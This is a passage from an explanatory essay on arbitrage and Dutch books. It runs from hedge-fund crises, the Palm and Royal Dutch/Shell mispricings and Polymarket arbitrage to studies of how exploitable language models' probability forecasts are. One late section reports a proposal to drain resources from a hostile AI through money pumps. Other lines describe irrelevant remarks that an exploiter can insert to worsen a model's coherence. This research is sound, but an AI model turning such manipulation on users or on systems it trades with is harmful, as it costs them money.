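| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

An investor with $100 in the second version on Tuesday morning would have had $75 on Thursday evening and $93 on Friday. If the fund had halved its positions on Thursday night to limit its risk, the investor would have ended the week with $84.

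Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund or bank desk suddenly sold a portfolio of this kind, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. Other funds with similar portfolios lost money and cut their positions, which spread the losses. The quick rebound supports this explanation, because bad news about the companies would probably have changed prices for longer. The same simulated strategy showed no sign of distress in August 1998, when LTCM was failing, perhaps because fewer firms then combined bond trades with share trades.

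They had no access to the funds' own trading records and called their conclusions tentative. In a later paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data and again found signs of widespread forced selling. Their simulations of portfolios based on measures of companies' value suggested that the trouble began in July and lasted until the end of the year, so holding on until Friday would not have been enough for funds that used those measures.

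### Recent losses and some successes

Funds of this kind still lose money together. Reuters' *Systematic hedge funds hit with daily losses in October, says Goldman Sachs* (2025) reported that they lost about 1.8% in four trading days and cited crowded trades and simultaneous selling. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn't Escape the AI Slump in October* reported that an index of funds designed to be independent of the stock market lost 2.48% in October 2026, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell only 0.87%. Preliminary data suggest the funds lost money as crowded bets on AI companies unwound and managers cut their risks.

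These were bad months, but the funds did not collapse. Mackenzie and Cooper reported in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* that after another crowded trade went wrong in the summer of 2026, computer-driven funds' average gain for the year had fallen by a quarter, from 14.4% to 10.8%.

Spectacular failures attract official inquiries, so a list of them makes statistical exploitation look less successful than it is. The best-known success is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman puts its average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees and 39% after. Renaissance closed the fund to outsiders and limited its size, which reduces the risk that clients will withdraw their money or that its own trades will move prices too far.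 But Medallion is also a selected case, because thousands of funds have tried to beat the market and people write about the one that did best.

Lisandro Kaunitz, Shenjun Zhong and Javier Kreiner described a simpler success in "Beating the bookies with their own numbers" (2017). They averaged many bookmakers' odds to estimate the chance of each football result, instead of predicting the matches themselves, then looked for a bookmaker whose odds were unusually generous. For example, if the average implied a 50% chance after allowing for the bookmakers' margins, and one bookmaker in effect sold a ticket paying 1 on that result for 0.45, they would expect to make 0.05. The strategy made money in a simulation covering ten years and then in five months of real-money betting.

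The bookmakers responded by restricting their accounts. A bookmaker can stop such losses without correcting its odds, just as an agent with incoherent quotes can refuse the bet that would complete a Dutch book. The strategy's success is evidence that the odds were wrong, but it put little pressure on the bookmakers to correct them.

### Why a market price is not one agent's quote

LTCM traded against prices that resulted from many people's decisions. A pension fund may hold an old bond because it has no plans to sell, while a bank pays more for the newest one because it may need cash tomorrow. Both have sensible reasons. A trader may be able to profit from the difference between them even if each has consistent preferences, as with the husband and wife who disagreed about the weather.

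The bank's purchase may also have been worth the price. In September 1998, when many assets were hard to sell, the newest government bonds became especially valuable. Some of LTCM's profits from 1994 to 1997 could have been payment for taking the risk of such a crisis. If so, the people on the other side of its trades were in effect buying insurance, and their average losses in those years are not evidence of a mistake.

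LTCM's failure doesn't prove that those people were rational, either. An exploiter with a bad enough model loses to Agent 2 even though Agent 2's quotes are wrong. The fund's profits and losses aren't enough to judge the prices it bet against. One would also need to know what the buyers and sellers wanted and what they could have known about the risks.

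## Are certain profits taken in practice, and do the losers learn?

LTCM's trades could lose money, so its failure is weak evidence about exploiters whose profits are guaranteed. Traders can sometimes profit with hardly any forecasting, and experimenters have taken guaranteed profits from people in laboratories.

### 3Com and Palm

On 2 March 2000, the computer-network company 3Com sold the public a small part of its subsidiary Palm, which made hand-held computers. It kept 95% and planned to give those shares to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share therefore had to be worth at least 1.5 Palm shares, because the rest of 3Com could not have negative value.

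Lamont and Thaler (2003) report in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* that Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, which implied a price of at least $145 for 3Com, but 3Com closed at $81.81. At these prices, the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with more than $10 a share in cash and securities, was worth minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in total.

In theory, an exploiter could buy 100 3Com shares for $8,181, borrow 152.5 Palm shares and sell them for $14,497. After 3Com handed out its Palm shares, the exploiter would return 152.5 of them to the lender and keep the $6,316 difference and the 3Com shares. The exploiter doesn't need to forecast either company's profits, but 3Com has to go through with the plan. 3Com's promise was not legally binding and depended on a tax ruling, so an exploiter who treats cancellation as impossible is at step 2 of the four-step scale. The negative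 value lasted 47 trading days and disappeared when 3Com announced that the tax authority had approved.

The main obstacle was borrowing the Palm shares. Many of the brokers and institutions that held them had agreed not to lend them at first, and individual investors' shares seldom reach the lending market. The borrowing fee later reached 35% a year, and a lender could demand the shares back at any time. Short sellers had sold 19% of the publicly traded shares by mid-March, 45% a month later and 148% by July. The total could exceed 100% because some buyers lent their shares out again. The gap narrowed as short selling grew.

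Option prices indicate the full cost of betting against Palm. On 17 March a Palm share cost $55.25, but a trader who bet against it with options expiring in August would have raised only $43.57. An exploiter who sold borrowed Palm shares would in effect have received $16.26 for taking the rest of each 3Com share, but one who used options would have had to pay $1.56 for it. Lamont and Thaler conclude that the price was plainly wrong but that there was usually no arbitrage to exploit. Option prices did briefly allow one, and Lamont made money from it, though probably only small trades were possible.

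An investor who wanted to hold Palm until November could also have used options on the same day to get the same exposure for 23% less, whether or not 3Com kept its promise. Some buyers probably didn't know this. Others may not have cared because they hoped to resell at a higher price within days. The volume of trading implies that investors kept their Palm shares for only about ten trading days on average.

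Newspapers explained the Palm mispricing the day after it appeared, but this didn't prevent another one. In June 2000, shares in Methode Electronics became worth less than the Stratos Lightwave shares that Methode planned to give its shareholders, and the mispricing lasted 132 trading days.

### Royal Dutch and Shell

Unlike Palm's mispricing, the gap between Royal Dutch and Shell had no approximate date by which it could be expected to close. In 1907 the two oil companies agreed to pool their profits, with 60% going to Royal Dutch and 40% to Shell, but they kept separate shares. Royal Dutch should therefore have been worth 1.5 times as much as Shell. According to Nicholas Barberis and Richard Thaler's "A Survey of Behavioral Finance" (2003), Royal Dutch was sometimes 35% below that level and sometimes 15% above it. The mispricing lasted for about two decades, until 2001.

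Froot and Dabora (1998), in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?*, tested several explanations, including currency movements, voting rights and differences in the parent companies' spending. Differences in investors' taxes explained some of the facts, and the other explanations explained none. They also found that the relative price moved with the stock markets where each share traded most, as if local investors' moods affected it.

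Neither company had promised to exchange one kind of share for the other, so nothing forced the prices to converge. In principle, an exploiter doesn't need them to. Suppose Royal Dutch is 10% too expensive relative to Shell. The exploiter sells borrowed Royal Dutch shares for $110 and spends $100 on Shell shares with the same dividends. Ignoring taxes and fees, the Shell dividends cover the dividends it owes the lender, so it can keep the other $10 forever.

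But if the gap widens, the lender will ask for more collateral, as LTCM's trading partners did. The profit is certain only for someone who can hold the position indefinitely. Anyone else, including LTCM, is betting on how wide the gap will be when they have to close the position.

### Borrowing dollars and lending yen

Covered interest parity is the rule that borrowing dollars directly should cost the same as borrowing another currency and converting it, if the borrower fixes the future exchange rate today. Suppose a bank borrows $1 million for a year at 2%, converts it to 100 million yen and lends the yen at 0%. It also signs a contract to sell the yen in a year at 97.9 to the dollar. It will receive $1,021,450 and owe $1,020,000, so it makes $1,450 whatever happens to the exchange rate.

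Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks' standard lending rates left almost no gap of this kind. Du, Tepper and Verdelhan (2018), in *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity*, found that between 2010 and 2016 the average gap for ten major currencies was 0.24 percentage points a year on three-month loans. Because some of this could have been payment for the risk that a bank would default, they repeated the test with fully collateralised loans and with bonds guaranteed by the German government, and found average profits of 0.10 to 0.20 percentage points after trading costs. Du and Schreger (2021), in *CIP Deviations, the Dollar, and Frictions in International Capital Markets*, report that parity kept failing throughout the decade after the crisis.

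To explain this, Du and colleagues point to the cost of using a bank's balance sheet. Suppose regulators require the bank to fund 3% of every position with its shareholders' money, on which shareholders expect 10% a year. The $1 million trade then ties up $30,000 and has to earn $3,000. It earns only $1,450, so the bank doesn't make the trade. LTCM's problem of surviving until prices converge doesn't explain this, because some of these trades last only a night or a week.

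The timing of the gaps supports this explanation. Banks publish their balance sheets at the end of each quarter. The gap on one-month contracts jumps exactly one month before that date, and the gap on one-week contracts exactly one week before, which is when new contracts would start to appear in the report. Three-month contracts always cross the end of a quarter, and their gap shows no such jump.

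Gromb and Vayanos show how such gaps can persist in equilibrium. In their model, traders with limited capital choose the riskless trades that earn the most per dollar of collateral. They skip any trade that returns less than a cutoff, which falls only when they have more capital. The bank would earn 4.8% on its $30,000, so if another safe trade earned 8%, it would choose that one.

The customers on the other side of the currency trade need not be irrational either. An insurer that wants dollar investments without currency risk may have no cheaper way to get them. In that case, an extra 0.15 points is a reasonable price for the service, even though the bank makes its profit without forecasting anything.

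### Guaranteed profits on Polymarket

Polymarket is an online market where people trade tickets on elections, sport and other events. A YES ticket pays $1 if an outcome happens, and a NO ticket pays $1 if it doesn't. If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, a trader who buys one YES ticket on each for less than $1 in total has a Dutch book. But the sellers are usually different people, so each may have coherent credences.

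Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for such profits in markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. They grouped the trades each account made within about an hour and checked whether it had bought a set of tickets for less than the set's guaranteed payout, or sold one for more. They estimated that these trades earned $39.6 million. About $10.6 million came from YES and NO tickets on a single outcome, $29.0 million from sets covering all the outcomes in a market, and only $95,000 from logical links between different markets. The most successful account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions.

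Some of this depended on a probability model. Saguillo and colleagues let traders leave out very unlikely outcomes and estimated the cost of the missing tickets. A trader who leaves out a candidate with a 1% chance of winning will usually collect, but loses the whole stake if that candidate wins, so the profit is at step 4.

Because of the one-hour window, the total can also include profits from risky trades. Suppose a trader buys YES at $0.50, good news arrives, and half an hour later the trader buys NO at $0.40. The pair cost $0.90 and is sure to pay $1, but the trader took a risk by buying YES first. If the news had been bad, NO might have cost $0.60, and the total would have left out the loss.

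Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used stricter rules. They counted a profit only if the trader completed a full set within ten minutes, or bought tickets and converted them through Polymarket's own system within about ten seconds. They left out YES and NO pairs on a single outcome because Polymarket treats offers for the two as the same order. They found only 20 mismatches between these prices in a week of data with more than 308 million messages, and they attribute the mismatches to the data feed. They estimated profits of $291,424 for the same year, about a hundredth of the comparable $29.0 million. Their rules may miss slower trades that were safe, but they give much better evidence that a profit was certain when the trader took it.

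Polymarket's conversion system also helps explain which gaps last. In a market with outcomes A, B and C, a trader can immediately exchange NO tickets on A and B for $1 and a YES ticket on C. Both sides of the exchange are worth the same whichever outcome occurs.

| Winner | NO on A and NO on B | $1 and YES on C |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $1 |
| B | $1 | $1 |
| C | $2 | $2 |

If the two NO tickets cost $1.20 and the YES ticket sells for $0.22, the trader makes 2 cents at once and can reuse the money. Polymarket has no conversion in the other direction, so a trader who buys YES on all three outcomes for $0.98 has to wait for the result. If that takes six months, the 2-cent profit is about 4% a year, which may be no better than a safe deposit.

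In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes of mispricing in the direction without a conversion and only 36 in the direction with one. Of the 624 episodes whose duration they examined, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes, nearly the whole hour of observation. Among the rest, the median duration was 16 seconds without a conversion and 8 seconds with one, though the second figure comes from only five episodes.

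Competition also seems to have reduced the profits. The median conversion made about $1 until July 2024, 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and 8 cents by early 2026. Changes in the kinds of markets offered could explain part of the fall.

Prices for the same event on two platforms are harder to align. According to *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026), YES and NO prices on one platform are rarely inconsistent because most platforms set both with a single mechanism. A trader who buys YES on one platform and NO on another has to know that both will settle the question the same way. At the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but Polymarket's rules allowed only one winning outcome. A trader who had bought YES on Nepomniachtchi there and NO on him elsewhere could have lost both bets.

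### Taking money from people who reverse their preferences

In the laboratory, experimenters can make the trades easy and ensure that one person bears the whole loss. They have mostly used preference reversals, which occur when someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein first reported the pattern in 1968. In an experiment they published in 1971, 127 of 173 participants priced the rejected gamble higher every time they chose the safer one.

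Suppose Carla can have a 90% chance of $4 or a 30% chance of $12. She chooses the first gamble, but says it is worth $3.50 to her and the second $5. An exploiter sells her the second gamble for $5, swaps it for the first, which she prefers, and buys the first back for $3.50. She has lost $1.50 before anyone plays either gamble, so her loss doesn't depend on the odds.

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, traded against people's inconsistent answers in this way. The reversals shrank in money terms but did not disappear. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, got a stronger result with a simpler design. Participants had to go through the losing cycle of trades each time they gave inconsistent answers. They soon gave answers that nobody could exploit, and kept doing so with new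 pairs of gambles.

In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) tested whether the lesson would carry over to choices with no money at stake. Participants faced real gambles that exposed them to losing trades, and hypothetical gambles over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Reversals became less common in the hypothetical choices too, so participants had learned more than how to avoid one particular trade.

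But they removed the inconsistency mainly by lowering their prices for long shots. If Carla lowers her price for the 30% chance of $12 from $5 to $3, her prices match her choice and the exploiter's cycle stops working. The gamble pays $3.60 on average, however, so an exploiter who knows the odds can now buy it for $3 and make an average of 60 cents. Carla may be happy to sell because she dislikes risk, or she may have learned to distrust long shots. In later work, Cherry and Shogren found that participants also lowered their prices for long shots outside the choices that had exposed them to losses. Describing the losing trades to participants, without taking any money from them, had similar effects.

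Some of the original inconsistency may have been error. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010), in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that people's choices and prices agreed better when they had a financial reason to report their true values. In those experiments, a model of stable preferences with random mistakes fitted the data as well as any model could. If Carla's $5 was a mistake, she may give a different price next time, and an exploiter who has already bought the gamble to sell to her can't be sure of a profit.

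### Markets without a money pump

Ordinary markets seldom put one person through a complete losing cycle. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) tested what people learn from repeated trading when nobody exploits them in this way. People usually ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. This difference shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not decline.

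One reason may be that only some mistakes lose money in an auction. Suppose a gamble is worth $3 to a bidder who offers $5. If the market price is $6, the bidder doesn't buy and loses nothing. If the price is $2, the bidder buys and is pleased. The mistake costs money only when the price is between $3 and $5. Bidders whose offers determine the price should at least learn from such losses, but Loomes and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt even on this.

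An earlier experiment by James Cox and David Grether did find fewer reversals after repeated auctions, but its design could have produced that result without making anyone more rational. The second-lowest asking price became the market price, and participants tended to move their asking prices towards it. Since people are less sure what long shots are worth, the asking prices for long shots probably fell most, which would have removed some reversals.

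### What limits the loss

The amount an exploiter can take with certainty is roughly

(gap − costs) × size of each trade × number of trades the agent accepts.

Palm's gap was enormous, but few exploiters could borrow the shares, and those who could faced high costs. The covered interest parity gap applies to very large trades, but the first term is negative for a bank with the capital costs in the example. On Polymarket, a gap can be worth taking if the trader gets the money back in seconds, but not if it is tied up for months.

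An exploiter trading with Carla has almost no costs, and the profit is limited by how often she accepts. The experimenters could make participants complete the cycle, but outside a laboratory Carla could refuse the second trade. Loomes and colleagues suggest that people usually avoid such schemes through simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than by making their preferences consistent.

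The sellers on Polymarket have less opportunity to learn. One may have sold YES on A too cheaply while another did the same with YES on B, and neither sees the combined loss. New traders can also replace those who leave, so gaps can keep appearing even if individual traders learn.

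## How exploitable are language models?

A language model usually starts each conversation with no record of the others, so an exploiter can ask it to price related bets in separate conversations, where it can't compare them. Andrews and Sarkar did this with forecasts of share prices.

Andrews and Sarkar picked 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two shares for each day, for a total of 100 "stock-days". They showed the model the share's last 60 daily returns, without naming the company, and asked about the next day's return. They divided returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar treated these probabilities as prices and used the linear programme described earlier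 to find the largest profit an exploiter could guarantee.

In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the model assigned probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. These imply 0.7833 for a return between −1 and 1, but the model gave 0.8167. An exploiter who buys the two narrow tickets and sells the wide one keeps 0.0334 whatever the share does, or about 0.011 for each of the three tickets.

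Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models. The average guaranteed profit per ticket ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Nobody was offering to trade at these prices, so the figures measure incoherence, not actual earnings.

### What a one-cent cost would remove

Suppose each ticket pays $1 and costs one cent to trade. The exploiter in the example pays three cents in trading costs and keeps about a third of a cent. In general, the cost reduces the profit per ticket by one cent, and the exploiter doesn't trade if the profit before costs is less than that.

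Against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, the profit reached 0.01 on only six of the 100 stock-days, 0.005 on 15 and 0.001 on 48. If we treat each stock-day's average over five runs as a single figure, these counts and the average profit imply that the trading cost would remove at least two-thirds of the total profit. Ordinary trading costs would therefore protect this model on most days. They would hardly protect Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, because the cost would remove only about 5% of the profit against it.

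### How the wording changes the loss

Andrews and Sarkar tested GPT-OSS-120B by adding remarks to their questions that should make no difference, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of these remarks significantly increased the guaranteed profit, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from remarks that the user felt optimistic or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

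A remark like the last one can cause incoherence by pulling every answer in the same direction. Suppose a model would give 0.30 to an event and 0.70 to its opposite, but the remark moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70. The answers become 0.34 and 0.70, which add up to 1.04. An exploiter who writes the questions can add such remarks on purpose.

Some relevant information also made the answers less coherent. A news headline about the company had a large effect, as did instructions on how to make the forecast. But a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent. Asking about two shares and their combined results added about 0.0024 to the profit per ticket.

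When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in one prompt, the profit fell almost to zero. Averaging repeated answers reduced it much less, because the model answered 95% of the questions the same way in all five runs. The incoherence was mostly stable, so an exploiter could find it and exploit it repeatedly.

### Coherence and accuracy

The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Scores, where lower is better, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the guaranteed profits differed by a factor of almost 100. Still, the rankings by accuracy and coherence mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Daniel Paleka and colleagues, in "Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" (2025), tested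 selected logical relations between forecasts and also found that more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Removing incoherence always improves the Brier score, but often only slightly. In the example, the nearest coherent forecasts are 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806, each 0.011 away from the model's answer. Whatever the share does, the change lowers the sum of the three squared errors by 3 × 0.011², or about 0.0004. Dragonevskiy (2026) proves a general version in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extending a 2009 result by Joel Predd and colleagues. Because the guaranteed improvement depends on the square of a small number, it is tiny next to a typical score of 0.2. The strong correlation therefore probably arises because better models are better at both tasks, not because incoherence itself reduces accuracy much.

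### Is incoherence built in?

Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that language models will always be open to Dutch books because of how they choose their words. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, then picks the most likely one or draws one at random. Suppose a model gives some probability to each of three hypotheses about the right probabilities for A and B, which cannot both be true.

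| Hypothesis | Model's confidence in it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The model answers 30% for A because that answer has the most support. It answers 40% for B. For "A or B" it also answers 30%, because hypotheses 2 and 3 both give that figure and together have more weight than hypothesis 1. If the tickets pay $100, an exploiter sells the model the A ticket for $30 and the B ticket for $40, buys "A or B" for $30 and keeps $40. Weighted averages would have been coherent, but the model gives the most likely answer instead. Drawing answers at random is worse, because the model may then price the same ticket differently each time.

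The argument requires the model to be quite unsure which number to give. In Goldstein's general version, no hypothesis has more than half of the model's confidence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer five times in a row to nearly every question, which would be unlikely if it were that unsure, so this mechanism probably explains little of its incoherence. Goldstein accepts that the argument doesn't apply to a model certain of its answers, but he argues that training discourages such certainty.

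He also considers the objection that separate sessions may not belong to one agent. Within a conversation, a model's earlier answers of 30% for A and 40% for B are in its context, so it can answer 70% for "A or B". On this view, each conversation creates a separate agent, and the exploiter profits from a disagreement between two agents, as with the husband and wife who disagreed about the weather.

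Models are much more coherent within a single conversation than across separate ones. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 sets of questions about future events. The sets checked, for example, whether a model considered a film less likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. When each question had its own chat, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4.

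Dragonevskiy replies to the objection. Suppose a model learns from two equally common authors with recognisable styles, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. A perfect predictor of their text might give the claim a probability of 0.60 after a question in the first author's style and 0.40 after one in the second's. Both are correct as predictions of what comes next. But an exploiter can ask in both styles, buy a bet on the claim at 0.40, sell it at 0.60 and keep 0.20 whether or not the claim is true. The user chose the style, so it is not evidence about the claim. More text from the same authors would not remove the gap, because training never compares answers to the same question asked in two styles.

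The objection successfully defends the model's rationality in each conversation, but it doesn't protect whoever pays for the bets. If a company runs a thousand sessions from one account, the account loses the 0.20. If the sessions belong to a thousand different users, each may have a reasonable price, and the exploiter is like a trader who buys cheap tickets from different sellers on Polymarket.

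### Do models have cyclic preferences?

Goldstein uses a similar argument to predict cyclic preferences. Suppose a model has a 0.4 probability of answering according to the ranking A > B > C, and a 0.2 probability for each of B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. In pairwise choices, it favours A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. If it always gives the most likely answer, an exploiter can lead it around this cycle, charging it a small fee at each step.

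Researchers often assume instead that a model has one underlying ranking and that any apparent cycles are random errors. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this assumption and reports significant intransitivity for every combination of model and dataset, which no single ranking with independent random errors could explain. A mixture of several rankings, like the one in Goldstein's example, predicts the choices better.

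The test looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, the rule that if a model usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. A model that picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C 60% of the time breaks the rule without having a cycle. An exploiter could not rely on it to give up A for C. So the result is strong evidence that the choices don't come from a single noisy ranking, but weaker evidence that money pumps would work.

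Other evidence, however, suggests that models' preferences are largely consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that for seven models and four kinds of outcome, a single ranking correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of new choices, and the models passed checks for transitivity. Both findings can be true, because the choices that the ranking failed to predict may follow a pattern. An exploiter would have to find a cycle in the model's preferences, but one would be enough.

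*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' preferences also change with how the options are presented. If a model tends to prefer whichever option comes first, an exploiter who controls the order could charge it repeatedly to swap one option for the other. When the model is spending a user's money, the user bears the loss.

Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a hostile AI. This would work best against a system that forgets its earlier trades. He acknowledges that a system with a record of its trades could choose consistently, and a system able to hold large resources for long would probably keep one.

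### Learning from evidence

An agent can also lose money by updating badly. Filbry and colleagues tested updating with invented proteins. They gave a model eight possible types of protein, a starting probability for each and the exact rules linking the types to the results of experiments. The model then chose experiments, saw the results and revised its probabilities. A program applying Bayes' rule supplied the correct answers.

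Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' probabilities were far off after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true type a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments did. With reasoning, newer models' probabilities were almost exactly right. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the necessary method but made up the results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

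These errors do not lead directly to sure losses. Suppose a model gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.5 before seeing one of two equally likely results. It should move to 0.7 or 0.3, depending on the result, but it moves too far, to 0.9 or 0.1. The average of its later prices is still 0.5, so an exploiter who can bet only on the hypothesis and on the result separately has no sure profit. The exploiter can buy a ticket worth 0.30 for 0.10, but only if it knows the correct probability, so this exploitation is at step 4 of the scale.

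If the average does shift by an amount D, the exploiter can lock in a profit of up to D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth, the limit given earlier. The limit comes from the agent's ability to pay. In the proof in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, the agent starts with wealth 1 and the exploiter trades a number a of tickets, each paying at most 1. The agent loses aD for certain and must still be able to cover a debt of up to a. So

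1 − aD ≥ a, which means a ≤ 1/(1 + D).

The sure loss aD is therefore at most D/(1 + D). A shift of 0.30 would allow an exploiter to take about 23% of the agent's wealth.

Incoherence can lead to bad decisions even without an exploiter. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* includes tests on statistical and neural-network predictors, though not on language models. The tests used each predictor to choose which data to collect next, by two methods that always agree when the predictor is coherent. For eight approximate predictors, the methods disagreed on between 26% and 80% of decisions, so incoherence was a sign that a decision might be wrong. The harm from a disagreement was not correlated with the degree of incoherence and depended mainly on the predictor's accuracy. Two predictors were about equally incoherent, yet the average disagreement was nearly nine times as harmful for one as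 for the other.

### Training a model against an exploiter

If models are exploitable, developers could penalise them for it during training. Dragonevskiy tried this on small models in a preprint. In the main experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions while an exploiter bet against it. The exploiter looked for two mistakes: probabilities for a statement and its negation that did not add up to 1, and different probabilities for the same statement in Russian and English. Training penalised the model for the exploiter's guaranteed profit.

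| Training | Profit per ticket from negations (median) | Profit per ticket from rephrasing (mean) | Facts correct | Chain questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: facts only | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86% | 95% |
| Experiment 1: with exploiter | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Experiment 2: facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Experiment 2: with exploiter and calibration term | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

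In the first experiment, training against the exploiter almost eliminated the profit from negations, but in two of the four runs, accuracy on chain questions, which require combining several comparisons, fell to the level of guessing. The model can avoid losing to this exploiter by answering 0.5 to everything, because its probabilities for a statement and its negation then always add up to 1 and don't depend on the language. It can also do so by giving confident answers that agree with one another but have little to do with the truth. Either way, it avoids a guaranteed loss, but anyone who knows the facts can easily profit from it. If the model answers 0.5 to everything, for example, a person who knows that a statement is true can buy a ticket on it for 0.50 and collect 1.

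The second experiment added a calibration term, which penalised wrong probabilities on statements whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs now met the standard for stability, with no average loss of accuracy on facts. Dragonevskiy also reduced the exploiter's penalty and kept the best saved version of each model, so the calibration term may not explain all of the improvement. But training with the calibration term but no exploiter did not reduce the profit from rephrasing, so the exploiter had some effect.

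The method worked less reliably on a larger, seven-billion-parameter model. One run in four collapsed, although a few further runs with different settings did not. Before this training, the larger model already looked almost perfectly coherent when all the questions were in one format, but it was also almost completely confident in most of its answers, including those about fictional things it could not know. Low exploitability alone is therefore a poor target for training. The models were small and the bets came from templates, so the results may not carry over to larger models or ordinary conversation.

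### Betting in live markets

Live markets test model-dependent exploitation, because a forecaster can be coherent and still lose to people with better forecasts. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market. From 12 January to 9 March 2026, each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, where they could choose from the whole market, the same models lost an average of 1.1% in four weeks, but they traded less there, and one did not trade at all.

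The losses do not show that the models had incoherent probabilities, because any of the trades could have made money and some of the losses were trading costs. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents. All six models are also out of date.

Better forecasts might not have been enough to avoid losses. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) point to a leaderboard on which every AI agent lost money, although several made more accurate forecasts than the market. They show that an agent can forecast better than the market and still lose money, even without trading costs, if it bets the wrong amounts.

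| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Forecast | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The forecast is slightly closer to the truth than the price is when error is measured by squared error. But a Kelly bettor that divides its money in proportion to the forecast loses 28% on average. This is consistent with the earlier growth formula, which uses relative entropy instead. The forecast is worse than the price by that measure, mainly because it gives the most likely outcome only a 4% chance.

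Gu and colleagues propose betting in proportion to the difference between forecast and price. Here, the bettor sells 0.16 of a ticket on outcome 1, buys 0.22 on outcome 2 and sells 0.06 on outcome 3, for an average profit of 0.07. To see why this works, write p for the forecast, q for the price and t for the true probability of each outcome. If the bettor buys 2(p − q) tickets on each outcome, its average profit is the sum over all outcomes of

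2(p − q)(t − q) = (t − q)² − (t − p)² + (p − q)².

The first two terms on the right are the price's squared error minus the forecast's. The last term is never negative, so a forecaster who is more accurate than the price by this measure always profits on average, before trading costs. A slightly less accurate forecaster can also profit if the forecast is far enough from the price. Gu and colleagues prove that, for a given measure of accuracy, essentially no other betting rule offers this guarantee. An exploiter using the rule needs only a model with a smaller squared error than the agent's quotes, even if that model is wrong.

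They also ran an AI agent with real money on Kalshi for a month and describe its returns as very encouraging. One agent's results over one month are weak evidence, though, and one author works for Kalshi's research arm.

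## Must an AI that avoids exploitation maximise expected utility?

Language models can lose money to an exploiter, but some writers expect that more capable AI systems will not. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would remove any weakness that cost it resources for nothing, and that only an expected-utility maximiser has no such weakness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the risks of AI, made a similar case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In its simplest form, the argument is:

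1. A capable AI will not be exploitable.
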